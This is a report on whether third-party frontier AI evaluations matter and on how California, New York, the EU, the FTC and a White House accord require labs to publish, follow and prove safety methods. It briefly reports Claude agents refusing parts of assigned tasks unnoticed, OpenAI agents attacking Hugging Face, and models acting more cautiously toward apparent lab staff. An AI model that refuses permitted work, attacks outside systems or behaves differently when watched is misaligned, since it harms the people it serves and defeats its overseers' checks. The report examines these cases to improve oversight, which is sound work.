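A check is of limited use if the lab ignores the result. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the largest attempt to find out what happens next. Researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 separate findings and narrowed them down:

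- 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible hazard by the standards of the labs' own safety frameworks.
- 179 of those met the study's criteria for significant risk.
- For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented in public.

That leaves 25 findings with a documented response. A response counted only if the company described a particular measure, such as a change to the model or a restriction on access, and explicitly connected it to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

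The study measures whether outsiders can see a response, so the 86% doesn't show that labs ignored that share of serious findings. A company might fix a problem quietly, or include the fix in a new model without mentioning who found the problem. The study therefore can't distinguish a lab that fixes everything in private from one that fixes nothing. The lack of a visible response still matters, because the next evaluator can't check a fix that nobody has described. Labs could improve the figure with little effort by publishing a list of outside findings and their response to each, including findings they decided not to act on.

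### Who finds the faults, and which ones stay hidden

Labs themselves found most of the known faults in their internal operations. Google detected its misplaced penalty, and Anthropic reported its later training errors, the missing biological filters and the tests that were meant to be offline but weren't. Claude agents also refused parts of an assigned task without anyone noticing until a manual review by Anthropic three days later. Outsiders exposed the contractors' misuse of an API key, the behaviour of Mythos 5 in the British test, the missing model card and the weaknesses in two labs' monitoring.

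We would expect this division, given their access. A journalist can notice that a document is missing, but nobody outside Google could have seen which text a penalty applied to. Labs also had some outside help in finding their own faults. Anthropic found its fourth security incident while preparing files for METR, and according to thezvi, Anthropic had started looking for such incidents only because of events at OpenAI.

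Internal checks took months to find some faults. The biological filters were off for 11 months, and the January incident went unnoticed until August. Anthropic argues that its monitoring would reveal a seriously misaligned model. In response, thezvi points to the 141,006 test runs with unintended internet access. A misconfigured test and a scheming model leave different traces, but a company that overlooked misconfigured tests for months should be cautious about promising to notice a scheming model.

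We can't use these cases to estimate how common faults are, because a fault becomes public only if someone notices it and someone reports it. If people notice half of all faults and labs publish half of those, the public hears about only a quarter. People are least likely to notice faults that leave no record, and labs may be least likely to publish the most embarrassing ones.

Anthropic has published unusually detailed reports on its failures, so its many examples here don't show that it is the most careless lab. A lab that never searched its transcripts would have no incidents to report and would look safer. thezvi, who had expected mistakes at least as bad, was moderately reassured by the August report, on the assumption that Anthropic hadn't silently left out the worst.

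Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check whether part of the draft report misrepresented or omitted anything. The Next Web reports that the model's review described the section as candid and largely faithful, but criticized Anthropic for redacting one incident in full. The review rated that incident among the most informative about the model's alignment and said Anthropic could have published a less detailed account of it. A review by the lab's own model is hardly independent, but Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair.

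When a lab reports no further faults, readers learn more if it also publishes what it searched. "We know of no other incidents" could mean that nobody looked. Anthropic's statement that it searched 481 million transcripts and found four serious incidents is much more useful. It would have been more useful still if the company had planted 100 artificial incidents among the transcripts and reported how many the search caught.

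## Who can require a lab to prove its claims, and who does the checking?

A rule can require a lab to publish its safety method, to follow it, or to prove that it does. As of December 2026, California law requires labs to publish and follow their methods, and New York's will from January 2027. The European Union can also demand proof. In the US, a lab has to prove a safety claim only if an investigator or court demands evidence, and the current plan for outside audits is voluntary.

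### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies in full to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover the company's approach to ten subjects, including the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, and the risk that a model it uses internally gets around oversight. With each new model, the company must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. This is the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

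SB 53 doesn't set a minimum standard for the safeguards or require an outside audit. A company has to describe its approach to using outside assessors and disclose how far they were involved, but it could apparently comply by stating that it didn't use any.

The law also bars a company from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company the law fully covers. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators added the good-faith exemption when they narrowed the bill, and also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million.

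California's SB 53 narrowly defines the incidents that companies must report. Most count only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law, and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, regards the narrower scope as a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly independent audits. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to extend the law to models still in training, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

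The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer and colleagues, reviews the year since SB 53 passed. It describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. So far, the law relies much more on trust than on verification, since it doesn't give officials a right to inspect a lab's logs or test its models. Singer and colleagues call the law "a critical first step" and want California to build up its capacity for evaluation and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. They also treat how detailed frameworks should be as something California still has to decide.

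California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can still demand evidence in an investigation. He served a subpoena on OpenAI in September while investigating incidents that included the Hugging Face attack (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued the company, accusing it of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could put the public at risk (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). A lawsuit can bring out internal records that a lab would not publish, but it is slow and covers only a company the state already suspects.

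Employees can also provide evidence. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. An engineer on another team who notices that a monitor is off may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law could still protect them.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the act uses the same language on frameworks and the same size thresholds as California's law. Companies have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million.

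The more important difference is that New York is setting up an office that can write regulations, possibly including new reporting and publication requirements. The office might be able to make labs publish their monitors' error rates without a new law. Until it does, New York will also largely let labs decide the content of the method.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

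A company that signs the code's safety chapter has to give the Commission's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model. The framework must define measurable levels of risk. Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it is similar to a model already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The company has to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risks.

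The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, a much stronger incentive than California's $1 million per violation. Of these rules, the Commission's powers come closest to requiring proof, but they produce evidence about a lab's method only if the Commission uses them.

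### Deceptive claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it. The FTC doesn't make labs publish their safety methods, but if a lab tells customers that a monitor checks every session, the FTC can ask for the evidence. It would have much more trouble challenging "we take safety seriously", because that doesn't state a checkable fact.

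The FTC can treat a claim as deceptive only if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions, so a misleading passage in a technical report might not qualify. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it gets an order against the practice and can seek penalties if the company breaks the order. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. The subpoenas let the FTC see evidence that outsiders can't, but they don't establish that either company deceived anyone.

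### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, for which later statements list SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways.
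2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The accord had no dates at first. The administration's AI task force formally adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported, and agreed these deadlines with the companies on December 3:

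| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for its technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

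The auditors are rightly supposed to check whether the controls work. But a company can hire its auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to apply, and those standards are internal. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The published commitments also don't specify what the auditors may inspect, what counts as a failure or whether the public will see the results.

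A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the accord. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord may still have some legal effect, because a company that falsely announced it had kept its promises could face a deception case.

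An earlier federal scheme is voluntary too. Under a June 2026 order, labs can give national security agencies up to 30 days to review their most cyber-capable models, but the agencies can't block a release (Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026)).

### Proposals that are not yet law

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives, would require frontier labs to embed outside evaluators in their development work. OpenAI supports it, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body to test models before release. Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind at the time, had proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the US brokerage industry regulates itself under government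 supervision.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators alone can't change what companies do. She also wants measurement standards, a way to tell the relevant outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what evaluators find. These requirements are a good test for any of the proposals, because an embedded evaluator who discovers that a monitor is off achieves little if the lab can leave it off.

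### Who the evaluators are

The best-known evaluators of frontier labs are nonprofit groups such as METR and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Commercial firms also do this work, including the defence contractor Booz Allen. They have different sources of money and different relationships with the labs:

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who decides what it examines | Who decides what it publishes |
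|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors; it says it takes no funding from frontier labs | METR and the lab, since the lab controls access | METR, though labs have kept a right to redact confidential material |
| A government institute | Taxpayers | The institute, within the access that the law or the lab gives it | The institute, subject to security and any agreement with the lab |
| A commercial auditor | Usually the company it audits | Usually the contract | Usually the contract |

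The White House accord lets each company choose its own auditor. An auditor that depends on a company for its income has a reason to avoid conclusions that would lose it the contract. METR avoids this problem by refusing the labs' money, but it still needs them to give it access, and a lab could invite a less critical reviewer next time.

Personal ties are harder to remove than financial ones. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports criticism of evaluators' ties to the labs and to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded and promoted work on AI risk. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined the board after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR.

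The field is small, and people who have worked at frontier labs are well suited to evaluating frontier models. This explains the conflicts of interest but doesn't remove them. The same people also move into government and policy work. Of the contributors to the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one the California office that receives companies' incident reports. These ties don't show that anyone's judgement was biased, but they do mean that evaluators should disclose them and stay away from cases that involve their close relatives or recent employers.

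Embedding evaluators in a lab creates another conflict. Amodei has proposed giving them access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, warns that auditors who go to staff drinks every Friday will find it hard to criticise their friends. But he also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, so keeping them out of the building would hardly solve the problem. Shorter postings, with a second team outside the lab to review the findings, might be a reasonable compromise.

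Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from embedded evaluators' findings, but Amodei says it couldn't remove findings just because they were unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any such right defeats the purpose of embedding evaluators. The law professor Lilian Edwards expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions. Some secrecy is justified, so the dispute is over who decides what to redact. An independent person could rule on each redaction, and the evaluator could always be free to say publicly whether the missing material affects its conclusions, as METR was in its review of Anthropic's research on automation.

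A model may also behave differently with insiders. Krywko describes an August 2026 study in which the nonprofit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effect was small on average, but evaluators with employee accounts should check that they see the same behaviour as ordinary users.

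Finally, there may not be enough qualified auditors. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody else can check the work done in that role. If six companies hire auditors in the same month, some will probably get a team that can't examine everything.

### What financial auditing can teach

Companies have paid outsiders to check their accounts for well over a century, so the problem of the dependent auditor is familiar. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other work besides the audit. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding huge debts. In response, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 changed how auditors of US public companies work:

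- Independent board members hire the auditor, so the executives whose work it checks don't.
- The auditor can't sell the company most kinds of consulting.
- The partner in charge of the audit must change every five years.
- An auditor can't audit a company whose top finance executives worked on its audit in the previous year.
- A separate body, funded by fees on companies and brokers, inspects the auditors.

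Labs could adopt nearly all of this now. The accord already involves an independent board committee, which could choose the auditor and set its fee. The inspections would be harder to copy because they need agreed standards. An inspector can check whether an accountant followed the rules for confirming a bank balance, but AI auditors have no equivalent rules for testing a monitor.

Under all these reforms, the company being audited still pays its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories in Gujarat, India, normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80%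 less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

This is strong evidence that who chooses and pays an auditor matters, although measuring smoke is much easier than judging an AI monitor. Labs could pay into a similar fund, and a public body could assign the auditors. But random assignment requires several competent audit teams, and there may be too few today.

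### A vague method, followed exactly

Suppose a lab publishes this invented safety method: "We apply appropriate human oversight to our most capable models and address significant concerns before release." It follows the method exactly. An employee looks at a few conversations, finds nothing that seems significant, and the lab releases the model. The table shows how it would probably fare:

| Rule | Publish a method? | Follow it? | Prove it? | Would the vague lab comply? |
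|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Only in an investigation or lawsuit | Probably, if it writes something similar about all ten subjects |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | Yes | Only in an investigation or lawsuit, unless new regulations go further | Probably, for now |
| EU AI Act and code | Summaries at most, with details for the AI Office | Yes | Yes, if the Commission asks | Probably not, because the code requires measurable levels of risk |
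| FTC | No | It must not deceive customers | Only in an investigation or lawsuit | Probably, because it has made no clear factual claim |
| White House accord | Only a plan for its controls | Yes, but voluntarily | To an auditor it hires | Possibly, if its internal standards are just as vague |

A lab that makes more precise promises could fare worse under SB 53. Suppose its framework promises that a monitor will catch 95% of planted attacks, and the monitor catches 92%. California could fine the lab for breaking its own framework. A lab that promised only "appropriate" oversight might catch 40% without breaking any promise. SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to promise less, even though it was meant to produce better evidence about risk.

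Two complaints against OpenAI by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, show how much the wording matters. In the first, from February 2026, the group alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI disputed this reading but, as Fortune (2026) reported, also called its wording "ambiguous". Anyone checking whether OpenAI had complied therefore first had to decide what the framework required.

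The second complaint, in September, was that OpenAI hadn't published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders can check much of that claim by looking for the documents. A regulator could make more promises this easy to check by requiring every framework to state what quantity will be measured, how it will be tested and what result would count as failing.
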